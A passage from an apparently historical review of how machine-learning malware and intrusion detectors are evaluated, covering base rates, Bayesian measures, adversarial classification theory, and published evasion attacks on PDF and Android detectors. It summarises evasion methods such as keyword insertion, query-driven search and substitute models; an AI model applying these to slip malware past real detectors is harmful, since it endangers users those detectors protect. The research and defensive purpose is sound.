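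He then considers a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If ten records make one event, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. If a system detected every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but keeping detection at 100% and raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%.

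Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

### The same calculation for a malware detector

The naive Bayes detector that Schultz and colleagues trained on strings had a detection rate of 97.43% and a false-positive rate of 3.80%. Suppose a company runs it on 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It flags about 97 of the malicious files. It also flags 3.80% of the 99,900 benign files, or about 3,796. Only about 97 of the 3,893 alarms, or 2.5%, are correct.

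The detector labels about 96.2% of the files correctly. A program that labels every file benign is right for 99.9% of them, so it has higher accuracy even though it detects no malware. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, with the same two error rates.

| Share of files that are malicious | Alarms that are correct | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of calling everything benign |
|---|---|---|---|
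| 76.5% (the 2001 collection) | 98.8% | 97.1% | 23.5% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 96.3% | 90% |
| 1% | 20.6% | 96.2% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 99.99% |

A better detection rate would hardly help. At a base rate of one in 1,000, only 2.6% of the detector's alarms would be correct even if it caught all the malware. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to drop to just under 0.1%, about a fortieth of what it was. At the more cautious setting that the 2001 paper suggested for a mail server, with 65.62% detection and 0.39% false positives, 14% of alarms would be correct.

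An analyst could still use the detector to decide which files to examine first. A flagged file is 25 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random, and fewer than 3 of the roughly 96,000 files the detector lets through are malicious. But it would be badly suited to deleting files automatically, because most of the files it flags are harmless.

How much this argument matters depends on the base rate where the detector is used, and one in 1,000 is only an assumption. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates that malware makes up about 6% to 16% of Android apps, and cites work in which it makes up the majority of program downloads. At those rates most of this detector's alarms would be correct. Whether most alarms are false can also depend on the unit of analysis. McHugh reports that some of Axelsson's critics said a system can discard most traffic by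 protocol before making any difficult decision, so that it analyses far fewer harmless cases and can tolerate a higher false-positive rate. McHugh partly accepted this and saw it as another reason to settle the unit. A virus scanner could similarly skip files already known to be clean. Malware would then be more common among the remaining files, although those might also be the ones the scanner most often gets wrong.

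### Measures that include the base rate

By 2006 researchers had proposed several ways to include the base rate in the score. Cárdenas and Baras describe two and add a third of their own.

Gaffney and Ulvila (2001) used expected cost, which requires the base rate and the costs of a miss and a false alarm as well as the two error rates. In the example with one malicious file in 1,000, the detector raises 39 false alarms for each piece of malware it catches, so running it is better than calling everything benign only if a miss costs more than 39 false alarms. That might well be true for a bank worried about ransomware, and it is much more useful to know than the accuracy. However, somebody has to choose the costs, and two sensible people may choose very different ones.

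Gu and colleagues (2006) objected to that subjectivity and proposed the intrusion detection capability:

$$C_{ID}=\frac{I(C;A)}{H(C)}$$

Here $C$ is an item's true class and $A$ is the detector's output, alarm or no alarm. The entropy $H(C)$ measures how uncertain the class is before the detector runs, and the mutual information $I(C;A)$ measures how much the output reduces that uncertainty. The ratio $I(C;A)/H(C)$ is the fraction of the uncertainty that the detector removes, from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. Calculating it requires the base rate and the two error rates, but not a weight for how harmful each kind of error is. A program that calls everything benign gets 0. The strings detector gets about 0.79 at the mix of files in the 2001 collection and about 0.39 when one file in 1,000 is malicious.

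It is hard to say what a company should do with a value of 0.39. The measure also doesn't avoid assigning losses to outcomes. Cárdenas and Baras show that it is an expected loss in which the loss for each outcome is $-\log P(C\mid A)$, so the losses depend on the base rate and the detector's own error rates. Nobody has to choose these losses, but there is no reason to expect them to match the harm that a miss or a false alarm does to a particular user.

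Cárdenas and Baras preferred to leave the trade-off to the user and show it in a form that people can read. Few people can tell from a ROC curve whether a false-positive rate of 0.1% is much better than one of 0.5%. With one malicious file in 1,000 and a detection rate of 97.43%, the first means that 51% of alarms are false and the second that 84% are. Their B-ROC curve (the B is for "Bayesian") keeps the detection rate on the vertical axis and puts this share on the horizontal axis:

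$$P(\text{benign}\mid\text{alarm})=1-\text{precision}$$

Because the base rate is usually uncertain, a separate B-ROC curve is drawn for each of several values, from one in ten down to one in ten million. The strings detector's detection rate is 97.43% on every curve, but the share of its alarms that are false rises from 0.26 at a base rate of one in ten to 0.79 at one in 100 and 0.975 at one in 1,000. A B-ROC plot requires a full ROC curve and a plausible range of base rates, but no prices for misses and false alarms. If two detectors' curves cross, the plot does not show which detector is better overall. This is reasonable, since the better choice then depends on the user.

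All of these calculations assume that error rates measured in an ordinary test will hold in use. Cárdenas and Baras include an example of an attacker who chooses how often to attack, but that attacker cannot change the data the detector examines, so its error rates stay fixed. If malware authors reworked their files until the strings detector caught only 20% of them, and one file in 1,000 was malicious, a miss would have to be about 190 times as bad as a false alarm before the detector was worth running. Anyone who relied on the published rates would still calculate 39 times.

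## 2004–2010: the attacker enters the theory of evaluation

By 2004, spam had given researchers a visible example of attackers adapting to a learned detector. Many spam filters used naive Bayes, the method that Schultz and colleagues had applied to the strings inside programs, and at first they worked well. Then spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Whenever the filters caught up, the spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) formulated this contest as a mathematical problem. Existing methods for data that change over time did not allow the changes to depend on the classifier.

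### A game between filter and spammer

In the model, the filter first learns from messages that nobody has tampered with. The spammer then alters the spam, but cannot touch other people's legitimate mail. Each alteration has a cost and each message that gets through earns a fixed amount, so the spammer gives up on a message if disguising it would cost more than it earns. (A sales pitch that nobody can recognise sells nothing.)

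A naive Bayes filter adds up a contribution from each feature of a message:

$$\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, for example whether a certain word is present. If the sum is 6 above the filter's threshold, the spammer looks for the set of changes that lowers it by at least 6 with the least effort. No known method finds this set quickly in every case, but an approximation took half a second or less per message on average.

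The filter then gets one reply. When a message $x'$ arrives, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

where $A(x)$ is the spammer's best version of $x$. A message that only just passes the old filter therefore becomes suspicious, because a disguised message would look like that.

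Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could either add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 with synonyms. These are the results when a false positive costs the filter ten times as much as a missed spam message:

| Filter and attack | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail flagged (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
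| Ordinary, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Ordinary, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Attack-aware, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Attack-aware, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam reduced the ordinary filter's detection rate from 80% to zero. Its accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 83.3%, just below the 83.4% it would have scored by calling every message legitimate. Its false-positive rate did not change, because the attack did not alter legitimate mail.

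The attack-aware filter's results came from a favorable test, in which the spammer was still trying to beat the ordinary filter and did not know that a new one was in use. Each side also knew the other's costs, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice. Taken literally, the new filter's formula even gives undisguised spam a probability of zero if the sender had a worthwhile way to disguise it, so a spammer who skipped the disguise would get through. When the researchers ran the game with added words for many rounds, the two sides never reached stable strategies. Words that helped the spammer in one round stopped helping in the next and then became useful again.

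The 2001 malware researchers thought that defeating naive Bayes would take changes to a significant number of features. In Dalvi's experiments, 20 added words were enough to get every message past the ordinary filter. That number doesn't carry over to malware, because programs can contain far more strings than an email has words, but his group had at least measured how much change their filter could withstand.

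### How much the attacker has to know

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit others to see whether the filter blocks them. They asked how many submissions the attacker needs to find an accepted message that differs from the original sales pitch by nearly as little as possible. They called an attack efficient if this number grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the number of features.

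In 2005, Lowd and Meek proved that efficient attacks exist against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades detection. If they are yes-or-no features that are all equally hard to change, the attacker can evade detection with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Working out which yes-or-no features affect the classifier can be computationally intractable, but the attacker can find such a disguise without knowing. Keeping the model secret therefore protects it less than one might expect.

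Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients. The simulated attacker could change only ordinary English words. With a list of 1,000 words, the median number of queries was between 9,000 and 25,000, depending on the filter and the list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it was 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. The median number of words changed was between 10 and 34. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter, the attacker could not find even one word that changed the classification. Lowd and Meek had not designed their method to save queries, and they thought that someone who knew about email could succeed with far fewer.

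An email provider might notice thousands of test messages going to one account, but a virus writer who has bought a copy of an antivirus scanner can test any number of files at home. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) similarly argue in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that if many sites use the same intrusion-detection classifier, an attacker with access to it can check in advance what all of them will let through.

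Their paper also sorts attacks on learning systems along three lines:

- A *causative* attack influences the training data, while an *exploratory* one leaves the training alone and looks for weaknesses in the result.
- An *integrity* attack gets malicious items accepted. An *availability* attack causes so many errors, false alarms included, that the system becomes unusable.
- A *targeted* attack concerns one item or a few, and an *indiscriminate* one any item of a broad kind.

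A virus writer who disguises one particular virus until a finished scanner accepts it is making a targeted exploratory integrity attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates a causative availability attack with a spammer who fills junk mail with ordinary words, so that a filter trained on it starts blocking ordinary mail.

The 2006 paper also calculates how many items an attacker would need for one causative attack. The detector accepts anything inside a sphere in feature space, and regularly moves the sphere's centre to the average of everything it has accepted so far. The attacker feeds it items from the edge of the sphere to drag the sphere towards a malicious item outside. If the detector starts with $N$ training items and the attacker has to move the sphere by $D$ times its radius, the attack takes at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ items. With 1,000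 training items and three radii, that is about 19,000. The model is very simple and assumes that all the later data come from the attacker, but it measures security by the amount of work an attack takes, which none of the error rates in the malware papers do. The analysis also qualifies the hope of Schultz and colleagues that retraining would favour the defender. It may do so when somebody labels the new files correctly, but an attacker can mislead a detector that retrains on its own verdicts.

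### What an evaluation has to state

These papers analysed particular attacks and defences, while Cárdenas and Baras asked what any security evaluation should contain. They considered the borrowed methods unsuitable because they came mainly from fields where nobody is trying to defeat the classifier. They repeat a joke that "the Reuters-21578 data set never tried to evade your classifier", referring to a collection of news stories used to test text classifiers. A borrowed method keeps the assumptions of its original field, and an attacker will start by violating them.

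They list seven things an evaluation should define. The table's right-hand column applies the list to the naive Bayes detector that Schultz and colleagues trained on strings.

| Item | What it settles | The strings detector of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Desired properties | What the classifier should achieve | Detect unseen malware with few false alarms |
| Design space | Which classifiers the designer can choose from | Naive Bayes models of readable strings |
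| Attacker's information | What the attacker knows | Discussed: the attacker may have the model |
| Attacker's capabilities | Which attacks count as feasible | Discussed: encryption, for example, with no stated limit |
| Attacker's goal | What the attacker is trying to bring about | Implied: avoid detection |
| Metric | How to score the classifier | Error rates on unaltered files |
| Assumptions | What must hold for the score to mean anything | Unseen files resemble the training files |

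In this framework, a classifier is secure if its score holds against every feasible attacker. The 2001 paper touches on each item, but its metric has no connection with the attacker it discusses.

In an *evaluation attack*, the attacker's goal is the opposite of the defender's, so if the defender tries to minimise expected cost, the attacker tries to maximise it. In a *base system attack*, the attacker has other aims, such as selling something by email. The second kind is more realistic, but a defence designed for it can perform worse than predicted if the attacker behaves differently, as Dalvi's filter would with the lazy spammer. A score that holds against evaluation attacks is safer, because an attacker with the same powers and a different goal can't do more damage, though it may be too pessimistic.

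### An attacker who controls only the attack rate

In the framework's simplest example involving a classifier, the attacker chooses only the proportion $p$ of events that are attacks. An operator must decide which logs to investigate, using an intrusion detector with a detection rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5. The operator can investigate nothing, everything, only the logs that raise an alarm, or only those that don't, or can choose among these policies at random. Missing an attack and investigating a harmless log each count as one error. The operator commits to a policy, and the attacker, who knows it, picks $p$ to cause as many errors as possible.

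Ignoring the alarms misses every attack, so the probability of error is $p$. Following them misses a quarter of the attacks and wastes effort on half of the harmless events:

$$0.25\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5-0.25\,p$$

| Policy | Error with no attacks ($p=0$) | Error at $p=2/5$ | Error with only attacks ($p=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore alarms | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Follow alarms | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Investigate everything | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
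| Do the opposite | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Ignore with probability 1/5, follow with 4/5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mixture in the last row guarantees an error of 2/5. It misses an attack with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 2/5 and investigates a harmless event with probability 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5. Because these are equal, the attacker gains nothing by changing the proportion of attacks. No policy can guarantee the operator a lower error, because at $p=2/5$ every policy has an error of at least 2/5.

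An operator who always followed the alarms would do worst, with an error of 0.5, if the attacker never attacked. Never attacking is then a successful evaluation attack, though a real intruder would gain nothing from it.

The guarantee covers only what the attacker is allowed to control, which here excludes the contents of the logs. If an attacker could alter them and reduce the detection rate to 0.25, the operator's mixture would miss 1/5 + 4/5 × 3/4 = 4/5 of the attacks. Constant attacks would then produce twice the guaranteed error.

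### Average error and worst-case error

For malware, the alterations matter much more than the attack rate. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the malicious files in a test set, and let $\ell(z)$ be 1 if the detector calls file $z$ benign and 0 if it flags it. The average error on malicious files is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i)$$

which is 1 minus the detection rate. Now let $\mathcal{M}(z_i)$ be the set of files that the attacker is able to make from $z_i$, including $z_i$ itself. The worst-case error is

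$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{z'\in\mathcal{M}(z_i)}\ell(z')$$

Under the worst-case measure, a file counts as missed if even one of its permitted versions gets past the detector. Benign files are not modified, so the false-positive rate stays the same. For the ordinary spam filter above, the average error was 94 out of 481, or about 20%, and the worst-case error for up to 20 added words was 100%.

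The worst-case error can never be lower than the average error, because the attacker can always leave a file unchanged. It can be far higher, and the average sets no upper limit on it, because the average depends only on how the detector scores the files in the test set, and the worst case also depends on how it scores altered files outside that set.

In a hypothetical collection, every malicious file contains a phrase left behind by one popular programming kit, and no benign file does. One detector looks for the phrase, and another looks for an operation that the malware cannot work without. Both have perfect accuracy, an ROC area of 1 and no false positives. If attackers can delete the phrase but not the operation, the first detector's worst-case error is 100% and the second's is zero. A larger test set from the same source would not reveal this difference, because its malicious files would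 contain the phrase too.

Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that making an algorithm more robust against the worst attacks will generally make it less effective on average. Choosing a detector by its average error can therefore favour one that is weaker against those attacks.

Testing a detector against an attack gives only a lower limit on its worst-case error. If the attack gets 30% of the files past the detector, the worst-case error is at least 30%. Even if it gets none past, some other permitted change might succeed. Establishing an upper limit requires a proof or a search through every permitted change, and the limit applies only to the changes the researcher thought to include.

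### Sommer and Paxson on the closed world

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was rarely used in practice to detect network intrusions, even though it was common in research. They focused mainly on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything else. The "closed world" in the title is the assumption that anything that does not match the known examples of one class must belong to the other.

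In "Outside the Closed World" (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson compared intrusion detection with successful uses of machine learning, such as product recommendation. Learning algorithms are good at recognising things similar to what they have seen, but people expect an anomaly detector to find attacks unlike any it has seen. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless, and an alarm that reports only that something is unusual leaves the analyst to work out what happened. Researchers also lacked good public data, and many still relied on the old DARPA and KDD Cup sets.

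Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They said it should cover where the system will run, how much harm a missed attack would do, how skilled the attackers are and how much evasion matters. They also asked researchers to examine individual false positives and missed attacks and explain why the detector made these errors, because error rates alone don't show what it has learned.

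In many settings, however, they considered the risk of evasion small and other problems more urgent, because tailoring an attack to a particular learning system takes skill and effort, and most attackers go after whatever is vulnerable. This is reasonable for a detector that one organisation trains on its own network. It is much less convincing for a commercial malware scanner, because a virus writer who gets past one copy gets past every customer's copy. Malware classifiers also avoid part of the anomaly-detection problem, since they learn from malicious examples as well as benign ones.

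### Why malware papers changed little

None of the papers above tested its ideas on altered malware, and most malware researchers kept using accuracy and ROC area. Nobody seems to have recorded why, so the reasons have to be inferred from the problem itself.

One difficulty is that an altered program must still run and do its damage. A spam message with 20 extra words is obviously still an advertisement, but a program may crash after a change to one byte, or do exactly the same thing after a change to thousands. In *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) name this requirement as one of the main differences between malware and fields such as image recognition. Their example is an Android app that uses a permission but no longer declares it, which causes an error when the app runs. They call the check on altered files an "oracle" that determines whether two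 files have the same function. In practice the oracle is a human analyst or an automated test in a closed environment, and the automated test can easily miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

This also makes it hard to specify what the attacker may do. In another example, Cárdenas and Baras limit the average distortion an attacker may cause when tampering with a watermarked image or recording. Dalvi's group could limit the spammer to 20 words. No such simple measure exists for programs, because the number of changed bytes is a poor guide to whether the program still works.

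Researchers also had no standard attack to run. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues listed measuring the effects of attacks among the open questions. They saw a danger in scoring algorithms against one type of attack, since attackers would respond by inventing types that the evaluation had left out. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, calls the subject an emerging field.

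The worst case is also hard to calculate, even in simple settings. Finding the disguise that takes an attacker the least effort against naive Bayes is intractable in general, and Dalvi's group left the extension to decision trees for future work. Lowd and Meek's main proofs and all their experiments concerned linear classifiers. Kolter and Maloof got their best ROC area with boosted decision trees, so neither method applied to that detector.

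Researchers in intrusion detection had nevertheless tested attacks on a small scale. According to the 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues, Tan and colleagues modified two working exploits in 2002 to achieve the same ends through different sequences of system calls, and the detector being tested no longer detected them. In the same year, Wagner and Soto built a framework for checking whether attacks disguised in this way could evade a detector, and suggested wider use of similar tools. Comparable measurements on learned malware detectors became common only in the following decade.

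## 2013–2018: detectors with near-perfect scores meet attackers who adapt

Many of the first such measurements concerned malicious PDFs, which exploit a flaw in the reader program to run code on the victim's computer. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked PDF detectors they had trained themselves. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, a website that scored any PDF a visitor uploaded. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked a copy of PDFrate and a second detector, Hidost, which was designed to resist evasion. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) turned to Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*.

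| Study | Result on unaltered files | What the attacker knew | Changes allowed | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Almost all test files classified correctly | The whole model, or only its features and type plus its verdicts on 100 files | Up to 50 added keywords | A simple linear detector missed nearly everything after 5 to 10 additions |
| Šrndić and Laskov | 97 of the 100 files to be attacked scored 100% malicious | The features, and in some trials the training files or the algorithm | 68 of 202 features | Median score fell to between 28% and 42% |
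| Xu and colleagues | 99.76% accuracy for PDFrate, 99.96% for Hidost | The score of every file submitted, and roughly what kind of features mattered | Additions, deletions and replacements, with no fixed limit | All 500 files evaded each detector |
| Grosse and colleagues | Up to 97% accuracy | The whole model | A limited number of additions to one descriptive file in the app | Up to 85% of malicious apps missed |

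The accuracies for PDFrate and Hidost come from *Classifiers Under Attack*, the slides of a talk by Evans (2016). The slides also show that the PDFrate copy missed none of the malicious test files and Hidost missed 0.56%. The Android figure is less impressive because malware made up only about 4% of that collection, so a program that called every app benign would have been about 96% accurate. But the network caught 92.4% of the malware, with a false-positive rate of 2%.

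Biggio and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5% and plotted the share of malicious files missed against the number of keywords the attacker could add, a format that later evaluations could have copied. The point at zero additions is an ordinary test on unaltered files. The rest of the curve shows how quickly detection gets worse as the attacker is allowed more keywords, and it rises more slowly for a more robust detector.

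### How much the attackers knew

Few real attackers can read every parameter of the detector they want to evade. Grosse and colleagues gave their attacker this access, so their 85% success rate may be a poor guide to an outsider's chances. Šrndić and Laskov observed that most successful attacks published before theirs also assumed full knowledge of the model. One could therefore argue that keeping the details secret is a sufficient defense.

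The PDF experiments give several reasons to doubt this. In one version of the attack by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knew the features and the type of algorithm but had neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker built an imitation of the target detector from 100 other files, labelled with the target's verdicts, and used it to plan the attack. Detectors missed only slightly fewer malicious files than when the attacker knew everything.

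Šrndić and Laskov varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically. The attacker always knew PDFrate's published features, and in some trials also had its training files, its algorithm or both. With the features alone, the better of their two attacks reduced the median score from 100% to about 33%. When the attacker also had the algorithm and training files, the median fell only slightly further, to about 28%. In five of the six trials, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%, the usual threshold for such a detector. They prepared the files offline and uploaded only the finished versions, so PDFrate's operators would not have seen a suspicious series of test submissions.

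The attacker in the study by Xu and colleagues had no inside information about the model. An automated search altered each file using the scores the detector returned. It evaded both detectors with all 500 files, and the PDFrate experiment took about a week on one desktop computer. This result most directly answers the objection about access, because an attacker can get such scores from any copy of a detector that displays them.

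The experiment still assumed that the attacker could submit as many files as the search required, saw a numerical score for each and faced a detector that never changed. PDFrate's website did display percentages, which Šrndić and Laskov thought revealed far more than necessary. A service that returned only a verdict, limited submissions or retrained often would presumably be harder to attack in this way, though the 100% result does not indicate how much harder.

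Hiding a detector also doesn't help much if the attacker can practise on a suitable substitute. According to Evans's slides, 387 of the 500 files altered to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate. Only 2 of the 500 files altered to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost, so practising on PDFrate was almost no help against Hidost.

### Detectors that had looked robust

Hidost's designers had tested it against an attacker who made malicious PDFs resemble benign ones. In what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Xu and colleagues thought that earlier studies had underestimated attackers by assuming they could only add material to a file, not remove it. When Xu's team allowed deletions and replacements, all 500 of their files evaded detection. The designers' measurement may have been accurate for the attack they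 tried, but it did not cover other changes an attacker could make.

Something similar happened in the study by Biggio and colleagues, where neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other detectors. This was because the attack searched for changes that lowered the score, and in many places small changes hardly affected the networks' scores, so the search stopped almost at once. A second version of the attack also favoured files that resembled known benign ones, and it evaded the same networks far more often. As the theory of worst-case error implies, the failure of one attack doesn't show that a detector is safe.

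PDFrate's designers had proposed defending against such attacks by adding examples of the expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked when the defender guessed the attack correctly. When they trained a detector on examples of the designers' attack and then used their own attack, accuracy on the attacked files fell below 10%. Adding examples of their own attack to the training data restored accuracy. A defender who uses this method has to predict the attack, but attackers can choose one after the detector is finished.

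Grosse and colleagues tried three defences for their Android networks. Using fewer features did not help and sometimes made the attack easier. Distillation, which trains one network on another's probabilities, reduced the evasion rate slightly. Retraining on altered samples helped most networks, though the size of the improvement depended on the settings.

### Checking that the altered files still worked

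An evasion rate means little if the altered malware no longer works. Biggio and colleagues changed the keyword counts that their detectors received and argued that producing matching PDFs would be straightforward, but they did not report opening any such files to test them. To keep the malware working, Grosse and colleagues relied on limiting their attacker to adding entries that should not interfere with the app.

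Šrndić and Laskov showed why attacks should be tested with real files. PDFrate's designers had simulated an attack by altering feature values directly, and found that it severely reduced the detector's accuracy. When Šrndić and Laskov produced actual PDFs for the same attack, it had little effect, because changing one property of a file also changed others. A test on feature values can therefore exaggerate the danger as well as miss it. Šrndić and Laskov also submitted every file altered in their own attacks to Wepawet, an online analysis service, which still identified all of them as malicious.

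Xu and colleagues wanted a stricter check because Wepawet could recognise harmful code in a file without confirming that the code would run in a real PDF reader. They opened each altered file in a virtual machine with a vulnerable version of Adobe's reader and compared its network activity with the original's. They counted an altered file as evasive only if it tried to contact the same addresses as the original and the detector classified it as benign.

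This gave much better evidence for each file but narrowed the sample. Of 10,980 malicious PDFs in a public archive called Contagio, only 1,414 showed network activity in the virtual machine. The 500 that the researchers used exploited just two flaws in the PDF reader. The researchers saw no reason for this selection to affect an attacker's chances, which is plausible, but the 100% evasion rate comes from a much less varied group of files than the size of the archive suggests.

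Hidost also missed most of the selected files before anyone had tried to evade it. Before starting the attack, the researchers took each PDF apart and saved it again, which left 1,384 distinct working samples. PDFrate flagged 1,378 of them, but Hidost flagged only 502, or 36%. In its designers' test, Hidost had caught 4,972 out of 5,000. Either the re-saving or the unusual selection of files could explain the drop.

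### What happened when Hidost was retrained

Evans's slides give preliminary results, under the heading "(Probably) Doesn't Work", for an obvious remedy, training a detector on the files that got past it. His group retrained a later version of Hidost once without new benign files and once with them. The slides are brief, but the new training data evidently included malicious files that the attack had disguised.

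| | Original | Retrained without new benign files | Retrained with new benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.9983 |
| Misses among 250 malicious files kept out of training | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| False-positive rate on a separate benign set | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Evasion rate | 100% | 49% | 100% |

The first row does not show the effects of retraining. The first retrained version resisted about half of the attacks, but it flagged more than three quarters of the separate benign files, too many for any company to use it to screen documents. The second retrained version raised no false alarms on that set, but the attack again succeeded every time.

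The accuracy could stay the same because the test set evidently contained few files like those on which the three versions differed. It would not normally have included malware disguised for this experiment. Its benign files must also have been unlike those in the separate set, since a false-positive rate close to 77% would have sharply lowered accuracy on any reasonably balanced test. The number of misses on new malicious files is also misleading here, because it fell from 12 to 2 in the version that the attack still evaded every time.

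The false alarms probably arose because the disguised files contained material copied from benign documents. A detector that sees such material only in files labelled malicious may learn to treat it as a sign of malware. Evans's later talk, *Adversarial Machine Learning: Are We Playing the Wrong Game?* (2017), gives figures that fit this explanation. Two retrained versions had false-positive rates of 78% and 85% on a set labelled "Genome", the name his group had used for the benign material in its attacks, compared with 30% and 53% on benign files from Contagio.

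These figures come from slides, and Evans noted in 2016 that more experiments were under way. They show that three detectors with the same accuracy to four decimal places can behave very differently outside the test set, but not that retraining must fail.

### Why the ROC area cannot show the difference

Publishing the ROC area as well would not solve the problem. The area is the share of malicious-benign pairs in the test set that the detector ranks correctly, so two detectors that give the test files identical scores have the same area, even if they score other files differently.

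Suppose two detectors both give the ten files in the earlier example the scores in its table. Each has an ROC area of 0.84 and, at a threshold of 0.65, a detection rate of 60%. An attacker then alters the five malicious files. The first detector gives every altered file a score of 0.01 and catches none of them, while the second gives them the same scores as before and still catches 60%. The detectors' published ROC areas are still equal, as are their accuracy and false-positive rates, because all three measures were computed on the original files.

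Recalculating the area with the altered files in place of the originals does reveal the difference. The first detector's area falls to 0, because every altered file scores below every benign one, while the second's stays at 0.84. Šrndić and Laskov did something similar for PDFrate, drawing new ROC curves from their 100 attack files and 1,051 benign ones. They found that detection had fallen dramatically at false-positive rates below 0.5%. An ROC curve can therefore measure robustness to a particular attack if the researcher carries out the attack first, but the usual curve was drawn from unaltered files.

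### Detection when only some attackers adapt

Most malware authors may never try to evade a particular detector, so an evasion rate of 90% does not mean that the detector misses 90% of malware. A simple formula combines the two kinds of test:

$$\text{effective detection}=\text{detection rate}\times(1-\text{share of adaptive attackers}\times\text{evasion rate})$$

The share here is the proportion of malicious files that come from attackers who adapt, and the evasion rate applies to files that the detector would otherwise have caught. Suppose a detector catches 98% of unaltered malware, half of the malware comes from adaptive attackers and 90% of their attempts succeed. Then

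$$0.98\times(1-0.5\times0.9)=0.98\times0.55=0.539$$

Out of 1,000 malicious files, the detector would have caught 980 in their original form. Adaptive attackers are responsible for 490 of these and get 441 past the detector, so it catches only 539. The buyer gets a detection rate of 53.9% instead of the 98% they read about.

| Share of malware from adaptive attackers | Evasion rate 10% | Evasion rate 50% | Evasion rate 90% |
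|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 93.1% | 73.5% | 53.9% |
| 100% | 88.2% | 49.0% | 9.8% |

If half of all malware came from adaptive attackers, and 90% of their otherwise detectable samples evaded the detector, raising the detection rate on unmodified malware from 98% to 99.9% would increase the share of all malware detected only from 53.9% to 54.9%. Keeping that rate at 98% and reducing evasion from 90% to 80% would increase the share to 58.8%.

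The formula can also reverse a ranking. A hypothetical second detector that catches only 95% of unaltered malware but has an evasion rate of 40% would come second in a clean test. It would catch more malware than the first detector once adaptive attackers produced more than about 6% of the malicious files.

The share of adaptive attackers is the hardest number to obtain. Sommer and Paxson think most intruders will not tailor an attack to a particular learning system, which amounts to guessing that the share is small. It may also rise once a detector becomes popular enough to be worth evading. The evasion rate is easier to measure, but it is measured against one attack, and a better attack would reduce effective detection further. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how much a result depends on these assumptions than for predicting what a product will catch.

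### What MalConv and EMBER were built to compare

While these attacks were appearing, other researchers were still trying to build better detectors for ordinary files. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that reads up to about two million raw bytes of a Windows program. They wanted to know whether a network could learn useful features without experts designing them.

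They trained it on 400,000 files from an antivirus company, and later used about two million. One test set came from the same company and the other from public sources, because a detector that does well on files from two sources has probably learned something more general. They measured ROC area and balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign files correctly let through. They compared it with byte n-grams, the short runs of bytes that Kolter and Maloof had used.

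| Training files | Test files | MalConv: balanced accuracy | MalConv: ROC area | Byte n-grams: balanced accuracy | Byte n-grams: ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Company | 89.6% | 0.958 | 92.5% | 0.979 |
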